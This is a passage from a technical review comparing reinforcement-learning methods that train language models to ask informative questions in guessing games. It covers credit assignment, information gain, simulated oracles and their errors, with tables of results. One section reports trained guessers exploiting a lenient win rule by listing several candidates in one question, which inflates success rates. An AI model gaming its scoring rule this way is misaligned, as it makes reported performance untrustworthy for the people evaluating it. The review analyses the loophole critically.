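In the four-game example, halving at the second turn has an advantage of +0.5 under that guesser's policy, and repeating has an advantage of −0.5. A return of −2 can only come from halving and a return of −4 only from repeating, so those games can be scored exactly. A return of −3 occurs with both, so its best score is 0, which is wrong by 0.5 each time. Half of the games return −3, so the average squared error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Scoring every game 0 would give an average squared error of 0.25, so knowing the return removes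 half of the uncertainty about the advantage.

No formula for turning returns into scores can remove the remaining error from a single game, but whole-game scores still favour halving the possibilities on average. The theorem therefore proves that whole-game credit is noisy, not that it trains the model to ask the wrong questions. It also does not prove that ECHO's scores are closer to the true advantage, since they ignore everything a question makes possible later.

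### ECHO against GRPO

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the generation before Qwen3, with ECHO and with GRPO. Both methods had the same rewards and settings and differed only in how they turned rewards into scores. The results are averages over three runs:

| Guesser | Games solved | New questions that eliminated nothing | Questions about a range |
|---|---|---|---|
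| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% | 23.1% |
| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained on the task | 43.1% | 25.4% | 48.3% |
| Reference player that knows the secret | 86.2% | 29.6% | 8.4% |

Later tables in the paper give GRPO 11.8 per cent, but ECHO's lead is large either way. ECHO's guesser also came to rely on asking whether the number is above some midpoint, which can always split the candidates evenly.

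Part of the lead may come from a weak baseline. Each group contained only four games, which is very few for a method that averages out luck by comparing whole games. ECHO's rewards also suit GRPO badly because slow play can earn a higher total. In the eight-object game, halving three times eliminates shares of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, while naming seven wrong objects one after another eliminates 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2, or about 1.72. Finishing early earns 0.1 per turn saved, but each additional turn can earn the same amount in small bonuses for asking a new question of a suitable arm. These cancel, so the slow game has the higher total. A turn-by-turn comparison avoids this problem because it never adds the shares together.

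Nath and colleagues also tested which part of ECHO's scoring matters. During the first 300 training steps, GRPO solved about a third fewer games than ECHO, while changing how the group average was calculated made no difference. They conclude that comparing games at the same turn is essential. But GRPO also replaces each question's reward with the total for the game, so this test does not separate the effects of the two changes.

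The game is easier than Twenty Questions in one important way, because the prompt lists the remaining candidates at every turn. The guesser only has to split that list, not work out what the answers imply. Even so, it solved fewer than half of its games, although seven even splits are enough for 100 numbers and eight for the 200 used in some tests. Almost a third of the reference player's questions eliminated no candidates, even though it chooses the question that should eliminate the most. This suggests that the program is partly responsible, probably because it could not always turn the oracle's answer into eliminations. The calculated belief is also exact only if the oracle is right, since a false answer can remove the secret.

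A second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build a Lego structure from descriptions given by three other models. ECHO beat GRPO again, but the main reward was the change in how much of the structure was correct. The result supports giving each turn its own credit, but it is only indirect evidence for rewarding changes in belief.

### UserRL and the score of the whole game

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that how GRPO scores whole games consistently mattered more than how it divides rewards among turns, which seems to contradict both methods. They varied the scoring and the division of rewards separately, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work with simulated users in a range of environments, including a game of guessing what the user is thinking of.

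They compared two such scores. One adds up all the rewards, and the other discounts later rewards, so that it favours early progress.

For the turns, they tried giving every turn the same reward, giving each turn its own reward, adding discounted future rewards to it, and rescaling it so that small progress still counts. Using each turn's own reward unchanged made training collapse, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the rewards being too sparse. Their formula for the advantage probably contributed. It subtracts the average score of whole games from the reward of a single turn:

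Aₜ = (r̃ₜ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where r̃ₜ is the turn's reward after any rescaling and R is the score of a whole game. Suppose half of the games in a group succeed and the only reward is 1 for the final answer. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5. The winning answer scores +1, and every other question scores −1, whether its game succeeded or failed. Such scores cannot teach the guesser which earlier questions helped.

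ΔBelief-RL and ECHO avoid both problems because they reward most useful questions and compare them with others from the same turn. UserRL is therefore weak evidence against belief rewards, and better evidence that a turn reward can fail when its baseline does not match it.

It also suggests a simpler use of beliefs. The plain sum of belief gains is the same for every win, but a discounted sum is not. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 1.88 for the two games that halve the candidates at the second turn and 1.76 for the two that repeat a question, regardless of lucky or unlucky names. GRPO could use this total as its score for the whole game, although a repetition would still lower the score of the good questions in the same game. This experiment would show how much of ΔBelief-RL's gain depends on scoring turns separately.

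In agreement with ΔBelief-RL, UserRL also found that models which first imitated good conversations improved much more with reinforcement learning, in some environments by over 100 per cent. The original Qwen3-1.7B won no games of Twenty Questions, so without imitation its groups would have contained no wins to compare.

### Does confidence rise with information or with turns?

Belief rewards assume that the guesser's belief rises because an answer was informative. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related assumption on Twenty Questions and Guess My City. It uses fixed conversations about 226 entities and 223 cities, in which one model gives a useful hint at every turn until another model can identify the answer and rule out alternatives. Four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters guess the answer after each turn, and the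 paper measures their confidence in several ways.

To separate the effect of information from the effect of length, they replace a useful hint with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "yes". They compare confidence before the turn, after the real hint and after the placebo. A sound confidence measure should rise only after the real hint.

Of the measures tested, P(Sufficient) was the best at telling hints from filler. It has the model judge whether the clues so far leave only one possible answer. Common alternatives include asking the model to state a confidence score and self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

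Self-consistency is the closest of these to the belief in ΔBelief-RL, since both depend on how often the model would give a particular answer. It did not rise steadily from turn to turn. Zhang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it shows no trend. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistency had a τ of 0.37 in Twenty Questions and 0.09 in Guess My City.

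These figures describe confidence in the model's current guess, which may change from turn to turn. Confidence in the true answer, which ΔBelief-RL uses, rose more steadily. This supports ΔBelief-RL's choice of signal, but the experiment did not measure the probability after "Is the secret", and its models were not trained on belief rewards.

A rise in belief that depends only on the number of turns would do little harm in ΔBelief-RL, because the method compares each gain with gains at the same turn in other games. Suppose every gain at turn 10 is 0.3 too high. A useless question then gains 0.3 and one that halves the candidates gains 0.99, but the difference is still 0.69, and the comparison removes the shared 0.3. The error would matter if a program added up the gains or compared gains from different turns.

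Filler is a problem when it raises confidence more in some games than in others. If a long, detailed but uninformative question raises the belief more than a short one, comparing games at the same turn rewards the wording. Clipping adds to the problem because it keeps random rises and removes random falls. A belief that moves up or down by 0.5 with equal probability receives an average reward of 0.25 per turn without any progress. Inserting placebo questions of different lengths into ΔBelief-RL's own training games would measure these errors.

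P(Sufficient) would not be a direct replacement, even though it distinguishes hints from filler better. In the eight-object game, it would be zero for an ideal guesser until only one object is left. A question that narrows eight objects to four would therefore earn nothing, and the question that eliminates the last alternative would earn the whole reward.

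## When looking one question ahead is enough

ΔBelief-RL and ECHO reward a question only for what its own answer reveals, ignoring what that answer makes possible later. Both still beat training on the result of the whole game. Perhaps a guesser that always asks whichever question will reveal the most right away could do almost as well as one that plans ahead.

### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the guesser is about the target. If each possible target has probability p, the entropy in bits is

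H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 3 bits for eight equally likely objects, 2 bits for four and 0 for one. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question x is the average fall in entropy over its possible answers y:

EIG(x) = H(target) − E[ H(target | y) ]

A question that splits eight objects in half gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit. A question that separates two of them from the other six leaves two objects a quarter of the time and six the rest of the time, so it gains 3 − (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2.58) = 0.81 bits. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) proves that if the candidates are equally likely and the oracle is truthful, the best question with a given number of answers splits the candidates into equal groups. Questions with more possible answers can gain more, and one with 20 equally likely answers in Guess My City would gain 4.3 bits.

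If the oracle's answers are unreliable, it is easier to calculate the same quantity from the answers:

EIG(x) = H(y) − E[ H(y | target) ]

The first term is the guesser's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how much of it would remain if the guesser knew the target. Suppose a question splits eight objects evenly, but the oracle answers it wrongly a tenth of the time. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, less than for the two-against-six question with truthful answers. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether a famous person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict if the guesser knew who the person was, so it would reveal almost nothing about who it is.

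A greedy guesser always asks the question with the highest immediate gain.

### What the guarantees say

If a suitable question exists for every possible split, greedy questioning is as good as any plan. It matches the best possible score of −2.5 in the eight-object game and the −6.8 calculated earlier for 158 objects, as long as it breaks ties correctly. With two objects left, the player gains 1 bit either by naming one of them or by asking about a property that separates them. But naming loses half a point on average, while asking always loses a full point. Information gain doesn't include the chance of ending the game, so a greedy player has to break ties in favor of naming an object.

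Real questions can't split the remaining candidates in every possible way, so greedy choices can fall short of the optimum. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004, for the related problem of active learning, that greedy questioning needs on average at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely target. He assumed truthful answers and a known list of targets with known probabilities. For 158 equally likely objects the factor is about 20, so if the best strategy averaged 7.4 questions, the upper bound for greedy questioning would be about 150. Naming the objects one by one averages only 79.5 questions, so the bound is too loose to be useful at this size.

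*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identifies a general property that makes greedy choices competitive with the best strategy. Roughly, the expected benefit of an action must never increase as more observations come in. Information gain lacks this property. Naming one of eight objects gains an expected 0.54 bits, but naming the same object when only two are left gains 1 bit.

The property does hold if benefit means the share of the original objects that a question eliminates. If the remaining objects that would get a "yes" make up a share a of the original list, and those that would get a "no" make up a share b, the expected share eliminated is

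2ab / (a + b)

Further answers can only reduce a and b, and therefore this quantity. For yes-or-no questions with truthful answers and equally likely objects, the most even split maximises both measures, so the guarantee also covers a guesser that maximises information gain.

We can get a more useful bound by assuming that, whatever objects remain, some question leaves at most two thirds of them. A greedy guesser then needs at most 11 questions to narrow 158 objects to one, compared with 8 for perfect halving, so planning could save at most three questions in the worst case. The greedy guesser does badly only if the available questions split the objects much less evenly than this.

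### A question that unlocks another

Suppose we change the eight-object game so that the guesser can either name objects one at a time or ask an unlocking question. The answer to that question reveals nothing about the target, but the oracle will then take a second question, whose answer identifies the target.

| First move | Gain from the first question | Gain from two questions | Expected return |
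|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object, then keep naming | 0.54 bits | 1.06 bits | −3.5 |
| Ask the unlocking question | 0 | 3 bits | −2 |

A reward for immediate information never favours the unlocking question, even though asking it saves one and a half points on average. This breaks Golovin and Krause's condition, because unlocking raises the second question's benefit from nothing to complete knowledge. Looking two questions ahead is enough to correct the choice. If γ is the weight on the second question's gain, this favours unlocking when 3γ is more than 0.54 + 0.52γ, or when γ is above about 0.22. Planning matters less as the list shrinks. With five objects left, naming them one by one loses two points on average, the same as unlocking, and with fewer objects naming is better.

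Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to identify one of 32 diseases using 24 tests, only eight of which are informative in any given case. A 25th test reveals which eight are informative but nothing about the disease itself. One version learned from the information gained by its next test, and the other from the information gained by its next two tests.

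The second version learned to start with the 25th test. After one test, a program that used the results perfectly could identify the disease in 3.1 per cent of its cases, compared with 5.2 per cent for the version that looked one test ahead. After five tests, the second version was ahead, with 75.0 per cent compared with 30.2 per cent. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

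Medical diagnosis has similar dependencies, though usually less extreme. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested models on diagnostic pathways in which one finding determines which question matters next. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models were less accurate when they asked in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every finding they needed.

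### Do the guessing games contain such questions?

Twenty Questions should not contain a true unlocking question if the oracle is truthful and its answer depends only on the target and the current question. A question then has zero gain only if every remaining object would get the same answer, so asking it eliminates nothing and leaves the guesser in the same position with one point less. In the medical task, by contrast, the first test reveals a second hidden fact that affects the other answers.

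Guess My City could contain weak unlocking questions because the oracle speaks as a resident of the city. Asking whether the resident follows football reveals little about the city, but it helps the guesser judge whether a question about the local team is likely to get a useful answer. Asking about the team directly is still usually better, because it also takes one turn and may reveal the city immediately.

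Both games do contain a subtler reason to plan. Suppose three properties each split eight objects evenly and together identify every object. Asking whether the object has at least two of them also splits the objects four against four, so it gains 1 bit, the same as asking about a single property. But asking about any single property next splits the remaining four objects three against one, which gains only 0.81 bits. A greedy guesser compares only immediate gains, so it cannot tell that this opening question makes the next one less informative.

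Kriz and colleagues looked for such differences in games about animals. In each of 160 positions, GPT-5 proposed four questions and then played eight continuations after each. During the first three turns, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over a longer horizon in only about 20 to 40 per cent of positions. By turns 8 to 10, the share had risen to 60 to 70 per cent.

The early disagreement is less dramatic than it looks, since choosing at random among four questions would give 25 per cent agreement. Eight continuations are too few to rank similar questions reliably, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The disagreement had a modest effect on the game. Choosing the first question for its immediate gain left 28.0 animals on average after two questions, compared with 25.8 when the choice was based on both questions. After three questions, the figures were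 20.3 and 18.0. Even these differences may exaggerate the benefit of planning, since the analysis seems to select and score each question using the same simulated games.

### Calculating the gain during play

A guesser can choose questions by information gain without training if it can list the possible targets and predict the oracle's answers. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and proposes five questions. It then answers each question for each animal and asks the oracle the question that splits the 20 animals most evenly.

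They tested the method on 15 animals, with five runs of ten questions for each. After every answer, the model ranked ten guesses. It scored 10 if the true animal came first and 0 if it was missing. The table gives the average scores after ten questions:

| Model | First question it proposes | Model chooses from five | Highest gain among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
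| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

Calculating the gain helped all three models, but with GPT-4o-mini it was hardly better than having the model choose from the same five questions. By the paper's count, the calculation takes 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 model calls per question, excluding the calls that check whether the animals fit earlier answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this extra computation negligible when a real answer is valuable. That is reasonable when the oracle is a busy doctor, but less so when it is another cheap model.

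BED-LLM also has the model list candidates, removes those that contradict earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It differs mainly in subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the guesser knew the target. Choudhury and colleagues tested it with six models on lists of 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, none of which the guesser could see. Averaging their published success rates over the 18 combinations gives:

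| Method | Games won |
|---|---|
| Model simply asks a question | 30.3% |
| Model reasons before each question | 39.5% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 55.4% |
| BED-LLM | 70.7% |
| BED-LLM, ignoring unreliable answers | 57.6% |
| BED-LLM, with the model choosing the question | 38.6% |
| BED-LLM, without removing contradicted candidates | 26.8% |

The paper reports an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over simple prompting, slightly less than the 40.4 in this table, perhaps because its average includes other tests. Either figure is large for a method that never looks beyond the next answer. Allowing for unreliable answers added 13 points. Removing contradicted candidates mattered even more. Without this step, choosing questions by calculation did worse than simply asking one. But the final guess also comes from the candidate list, so the experiment does not show how much of that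 benefit came from better questions.

### Training a model to ask informative questions

A model can be trained on questions ranked by information gain so that it doesn't need to calculate the gain during a game. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used Llama 2-Chat 7B to generate questions about sets of eight listed candidates and predict the answer for each candidate. They then trained the same model with DPO on 55,000 pairs of questions. The better question in each pair splits the remaining candidates evenly, for a gain of 1 bit, and the worse one gains less than 0.8 bits.

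By the calculation above, a two-against-six split gains 0.81 bits, so it is too good to count as a bad example. The bad questions therefore single out one object or none when there are eight candidates, and eliminate nothing when there are four. The model learns mainly to stop wasting turns and to delay naming individual objects, and no example rewards a question for helping a later one.

| Test | Candidates | Games won, before → after | Questions per won game, before → after |
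|---|---|---|---|
| New objects from familiar categories | 8 | 56.7% → 68.9% | 7.1 → 5.2 |
| Things from new categories | 8 | 51.1% → 61.1% | 7.5 → 5.2 |
| Celebrities | 8 | 71.1% → 72.2% | 7.6 → 5.1 |
| New objects from familiar categories | 16 | 44.4% → 51.1% | 9.5 → 6.3 |
| Concrete and abstract concepts | 29 | 17.2% → 31.0% | 8.8 → 8.1 |

The trained model needs no extra calculation during play, but it still played poorly. With eight listed candidates and twenty questions, naming each candidate in turn would win every game, in 4.5 questions on average. A guesser that does worse than this needs to keep track of the list before planning ahead.

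Kriz and colleagues' main method, AR-BED, trains a guesser by reinforcement learning with information gain as the reward. The method uses a fixed list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimates how likely the answer to a proposed question is to be yes, no or maybe for each animal. The guesser is Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, which reasons in writing before it asks. It writes eight questions for each of 1,200 positions from games that GPT-5 generated, and GRPO compares the questions' expected gains. The reward does not include the result of the game.

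ΔBelief-RL scores a question using the one actual target, while AR-BED averages the score over every animal that could still be the target. In a direct test, the guesser trained with the averaged reward found 43.3 per cent of animals, compared with 34.0 per cent for the guesser whose reward depended on the actual target and answer. The guesser trained with the averaged reward also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3 against 23.3 per cent).

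Training with a fixed list can also teach a model to ask the wrong questions. When the list contained 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, asking whether the target was a mammal received almost no reward, because the answer was yes for every animal on the list. The model trained with the mammal list found only 16.7 per cent of animals, compared with 41.3 per cent for the model trained with the varied list.

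AR-BED took 38.9 seconds to play a game, while BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds, or about 40 minutes, so training can make play much faster. AR-BED also won more games, but it had learned from GPT-5's estimates of the answers, while BED-LLM relied on the small model's own. The comparison therefore does not show that trained questioning is inherently better than calculating the gain during play.

### How much did planning add?

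Kriz and colleagues also trained versions of AR-BED on a weighted sum of the gains from two or three questions, with each gain counting half as much as the one before. Starting from the same 180 positions, the two-question version gained slightly less from its first question than the original did. Over three questions, it gained 0.017 bits more per question than the original, and the three-question version gained 0.012 bits more. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two-question and three-question versions means little.

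The original version gained about 0.48 bits per question, so even the better result was an improvement of less than 4 per cent. An ideal yes-or-no question gains a full bit while many candidates remain. That is not always possible, especially near the end of a game, but the guesser could gain far more from better individual questions than from this amount of planning. In another test, the researchers asked the guesser to predict facts about the hidden object during play. The versions trained to look further ahead were more accurate after five turns (32.7 and 30.8 per cent, compared with 29.7), but this advantage had disappeared by turn 20.

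In the offline ArCHer experiment, looking for better future play also helped only modestly. These experiments don't rule out a larger benefit from planning over many turns, but they give little reason to expect one in Twenty Questions, where a good question usually leaves the player in a good position to ask the next one.

### Informative questions are not enough

A guesser can ask informative questions and still lose if it does not use the answers. Huang and colleagues measured the average information gain of questions from different models in Twenty Questions. When people judged which of two questions was more informative, the measure agreed with them on 76.5 per cent of 200 pairs. Models that asked more informative questions generally found the target more often, but some models with similar average gains had quite different success rates.

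To separate asking from guessing, the researchers gave the same completed conversations to several models and had each one guess the target. Stronger models guessed correctly more often, which better questioning could not explain because none of the models had chosen the questions. A similar effect had appeared in the Entity-Deduction Arena experiments when a weaker model made the final guess in GPT-4's games.

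Huang and colleagues also found that early questions eliminated most of the candidates, but later ones often failed to separate those that remained and were more likely to have no clear yes-or-no answer. Avoiding these poor late questions does not necessarily require planning, because a guesser can recognise them by their low immediate gain if it knows which candidates are left and how the oracle would answer for each.

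A reward calculated from an external list, as in ECHO and AR-BED, gives full credit for an informative answer even if the guesser then ignores it. ΔBelief-RL calculates its reward from the guesser's own belief, so the reward depends on whether the guesser used the answer. A reward for finding the target also depends on this, but it does not show whether a game was lost because the question was poor or because the guesser failed to use the answer.

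## Simulated oracles, scoring loopholes and unseen targets

A guesser can use the oracle's answers well only if they are correct. In these games a model gives the answers, and often the same model determines whether the guesser has won. The score therefore depends on the oracle, the rule for recognising a correct guess and the list of targets, as well as on the guesser's questions.

### From fine-tuned to prompted oracles

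The early experiments used oracles fine-tuned on games about the benchmark's own targets. LMRL-Gym used FLAN-T5-XL, according to its appendix, and ArCHer used FLAN-T5-small, which has only about 80 million parameters. Such oracles may be much less reliable on objects outside the benchmark's list.

Later experiments mostly prompt a larger general model, which can answer questions about any target it knows. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B this way to test how well several models identify a city by asking questions.

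| Experiment | Oracle | What counts as a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| LMRL-Gym, Twenty Questions | FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | A program checks that the question ends with the target and has no other nouns |
| Entity-Deduction Arena | GPT-3.5, prompted | The question contains the target's name |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | GPT-5, prompted | GPT-5 judges the final guess |
| ΔBelief-RL, Twenty Questions | Qwen3-14B, prompted | The oracle finds the target, or a close variant such as "laughter" for "laugh", anywhere in the question |
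| Pedrozo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, prompted | The oracle judges that the guesser has said the city's name |

The oracle in ΔBelief-RL has the most to decide. It reads the earlier questions, reasons in up to two short sentences, and answers yes, no, invalid, repeated or finished. Three of these answers directly change the reward. If the oracle calls a sensible question invalid, the guesser loses 5 points, more than twice the reward for winning.

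### What one false answer does to credit

Suppose the guesser in the eight-object game asks a question that splits the objects evenly, and the oracle answers it wrongly but answers everything after it correctly. The guesser narrows the wrong four objects to two and names each of them, and the oracle rejects both.

The guesser now knows that one of the four answers was false, but not which one. If every answer was equally likely to be wrong, all eight objects are equally likely again, because each would require exactly one false answer. The guesser has then lost four points without narrowing down the eight objects.

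The table shows the credit that two methods give each question. The critic values a position by the number of objects that seem to remain. The belief is that of an ideal reasoner who expects 3 per cent of answers to be wrong.

| Turn | Question | Answer | Critic's residual | ΔBelief, clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | halving | false | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | halving | true | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | name | true | −0.5 | 0.59 |
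| 4 | the only other name | true | −3.5 | 1.59 |

The critic assigns most of the blame to the fourth question, although naming the last remaining object was correct. ΔBelief gives the same question its largest reward, because the rejection makes the guesser consider the true target again. The clipped gains add up to 2.81, more than the 2.08 for identifying the target outright, even though the guesser has made no progress. A method that scores whole games would lower the score of every question, including the good ones the guesser asks after restarting.

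Random errors in the oracle's answers mostly add noise, so training needs more games to average it out. Repeated errors are worse because the guesser can learn them. If the oracle always denies that a tomato is a fruit, the guesser scores higher by treating tomatoes as vegetables, but this lowers its score with an oracle that answers differently.

### How often are the oracles wrong?

In the Entity-Deduction Arena, volunteers found about 3 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers wrong. The LMRL-Gym and ΔBelief-RL papers give no comparable figure for their own oracles, and neither do Pedrozo and colleagues.

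The sample games in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, the paper that introduces ΔBelief-RL, contain errors. In two games about the Honeycrisp apple, the guessers ask almost the same question, whether the target is a red apple such as a Granny Smith. The oracle says yes in one game and no in the other. The question is also flawed, because a Granny Smith is green. In the start model's game about Ujjain, the oracle says the city is not in India, then places it in central India in its next answer. The guesser ignores the false answer and still wins.

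A customer-service game from the same paper goes worse. The hidden fault is a worn engine mount, and the scenario doesn't specify the make of the car. The guesser keeps asking about the make anyway, and the simulated customer answers Honda, then Toyota Corolla, then Honda again. The guesser never gets past the make and fails after twenty questions. Its questions were poor, but the oracle also made up contradictory answers.

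These examples show that errors occur, but not how often. Measuring the error rate would take fairly little work. People could check a few hundred answers, as the volunteers did for the Entity-Deduction Arena, and separate false answers from answers to questions that have no clear answer.

### Several guesses in one question

In ΔBelief-RL, any mention of the target wins. This creates a different problem, because the oracle can follow the rule perfectly and still reward a weak guess. The trained guessers learned to ask about a category and list a few of its members in the same question. The researchers acknowledge this and call it the optimal policy for their environment.

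Such a question has three useful outcomes, while an ordinary yes-or-no question has only two. If one of the listed objects is right, the game ends. Otherwise, a "yes" leaves the less obvious members of the category, and a "no" rules out the whole category.

The advantage is easy to calculate for an ideal guesser with truthful answers. If a guess may name only one object, n turns are enough to be certain of finding any of

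2ⁿ⁻¹

objects, by halving the list n − 1 times and then naming the one that remains. If every question can also list L objects, n turns are enough for

L(2ⁿ − 1)

objects. With lists of three, five turns cover 93 objects instead of 16. For longer games the ratio approaches six, which is worth about two and a half turns of perfect halving.

Real guessers gain less from turns they use badly, but the rule can also let them win after playing poorly. In one of the Honeycrisp games, the 4-billion-parameter guesser learns from its tenth question that the fruit is an apple, a pear or an orange. Five of its next eight questions are only about other fruits, including bananas and grapes. On the nineteenth turn, it asks whether the fruit is a Honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, and wins. LMRL-Gym's test would not have accepted that question, leaving the guesser only one more turn.

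The published success rates are therefore probably higher than the same guessers would get under a stricter rule. ΔBelief-RL's lead over StarPO is less affected, because both trained under the same rule, but it could still be inflated if ΔBelief-RL learned to use lists more often. Retesting both guessers with a rule that accepts only one name per guess would settle this, but the paper reports no such test for Twenty Questions.

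In Guess My City, a program checks that the winning question names only one city, and ΔBelief-RL keeps its lead there. The habit of listing examples still carries over. In the nine-question game about Ujjain, the guesser twice lists three cities in one question, the first time New York, London and Paris. The oracle answers these questions normally, so the check apparently only prevents them from winning.

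### Stronger replacement oracles

The researchers also tested whether their guesser had adapted to the quirks of Qwen3-14B, by replacing that model with two much larger ones and switching off the additional software checks. The table shows the percentage of games the 4-billion-parameter model won before and after training with ΔBelief-RL.

| Oracle in the test | Start model | After ΔBelief-RL | Gain |
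|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, used in training | 13.34 | 35.65 | 22.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.49 | 31.18 | 13.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.48 | 37.64 | 21.16 |

They conclude that success is robust to the change of oracle. The trained guesser remains well ahead, so most of its skill cannot depend on the training oracle's mistakes. But with Qwen3-235B the gain shrinks by almost 9 percentage points. The start model wins more often with this oracle, as expected if the answers are better, while the trained model wins less often. Some of what the trained model learned may therefore suit Qwen3-14B in particular, although this does not explain why the gain is almost unchanged with DeepSeek-V3.2.

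The experiment leaves out StarPO, so it does not show whether ΔBelief-RL keeps its advantage over whole-game training when the oracle changes. It also does not test the naming rule, since the paper mentions no change to that rule for the new oracles.

### The same targets in training and testing

LMRL-Gym and ArCHer both test the guesser on the objects and cities it trained on, and neither sets any aside for testing.

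A guesser that knows the word list has a large advantage. The final list for ΔBelief-RL has 4,678 nouns, about 30 times as many as LMRL-Gym's, so an ideal guesser would have to halve the candidates almost five more times to search it. A guesser trained on a fixed list can also memorise a tree of questions with one object at the end of each branch. If the oracle always gives the same answers, this tree works perfectly for objects on the list but may be useless for any other.

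ArCHer's ten-word version is the extreme case, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as a task with a shortcut. A guesser that recites the ten names in a fixed order wins every game within ten turns, without asking about any properties or reading the answers. With the full list of 157 words, the same strategy would win only 13 per cent of games. A high success rate on the ten-word version therefore shows that training can adapt a guesser to a new list, but not that the guesser has learned to ask good questions.

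*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* criticises ArCHer and one other online method for training on 157 words with no separate words for testing. The paper presents these as the only earlier uses of Twenty Questions for online training, but the Entity-Deduction Arena trained guessers with PPO in 2023 and tested them on new targets. PAPRIKA and Natural Language Actor-Critic also use separate test targets.

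ΔBelief-RL splits its list of common nouns at random, so the test words are new to the guesser but similar to the training words. Success on them shows that the guesser hasn't just memorised a list of answers, but not that it could handle a different kind of target. Tests on other tasks, such as Guess My City, are useful for checking that.

A fixed list is less of a problem when only comparing training methods, since every method has the same chance to memorise it, but a method that memorises faster may still beat one that assigns credit better. Researchers could check this within LMRL-Gym by leaving, say, 30 of the 158 objects out of the guesser's training games and then testing it on those 30. The oracle could still answer questions about them because its own fine-tuning included them.

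### Forty cities and three runs each

In a study published in January 2026, Pedrozo and colleagues independently tested PAPRIKA on a game close to its training tasks. The guesser has to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities in at most 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers chose large cities so that an 8-billion-parameter oracle would know enough about them. Each model plays three games per city, 120 in total.

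A second copy of Qwen3-8B acts as the pruner. After each answer, it removes the cities that no longer fit, and in unclear cases it removes none. The fall in uncertainty is the question's information gain, and finding one city among 40 takes log₂40 = 5.32 bits in total. In one condition the guesser can see the remaining cities, arranged by region, country and state, while in the other it sees only the conversation.

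| Guesser | Written reasoning | List shown: wins | List shown: turns | List hidden: wins | List hidden: turns | List hidden: total gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 | 5.21 |
| PAPRIKA, trained from Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% | 9.6 | 78% | 17.2 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 | 5.32 |
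| Qwen3-30B Instruct | no | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | yes | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 | 5.11 |

PAPRIKA shows no clear improvement over the model it started from. With the list hidden, it wins slightly less often, though the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 8. It also uses 1.5 fewer turns, which is about one standard error of the difference. Its information gain per turn rises from 0.35 to 0.40 bits, an increase the researchers call small.

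This is disappointing, because PAPRIKA was trained on yes-or-no questions in Twenty Questions and on city guessing in Guess My City. The result suggests that the gains in PAPRIKA's own paper may not carry over to a modest change in the rules. It does not contradict those gains, since the guesser in that paper could ask open questions about cities and had only 20 turns.

Reasoning makes a much larger difference. With the list hidden, it raises Qwen3-8B's win rate from 8 to 94 per cent. This is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off, while the two versions of Qwen3-30B also differ in their training.

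However, the total gains suggest that bad questions were not the main reason for the 8 per cent. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still gains 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which typically leaves one or two cities on the pruner's list, but the guesser usually fails to name the right one. It isn't told that there are only 40 possible cities, so it may still be choosing among many others. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid questions that reveal the specific target. The game ends only when the guesser says the city's name, so a model that takes this instruction literally cannot win.

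In won games, information gain per turn is also little more than another measure of speed. Every won game narrows 40 cities to one, so the total gain is 5.32 bits whether the guesser halved the list or named the city by luck, and only the number of turns varies. Perfect halving would take 5.8 turns on average, including the final guess, while the best model needs 7.1 when it can see the list.

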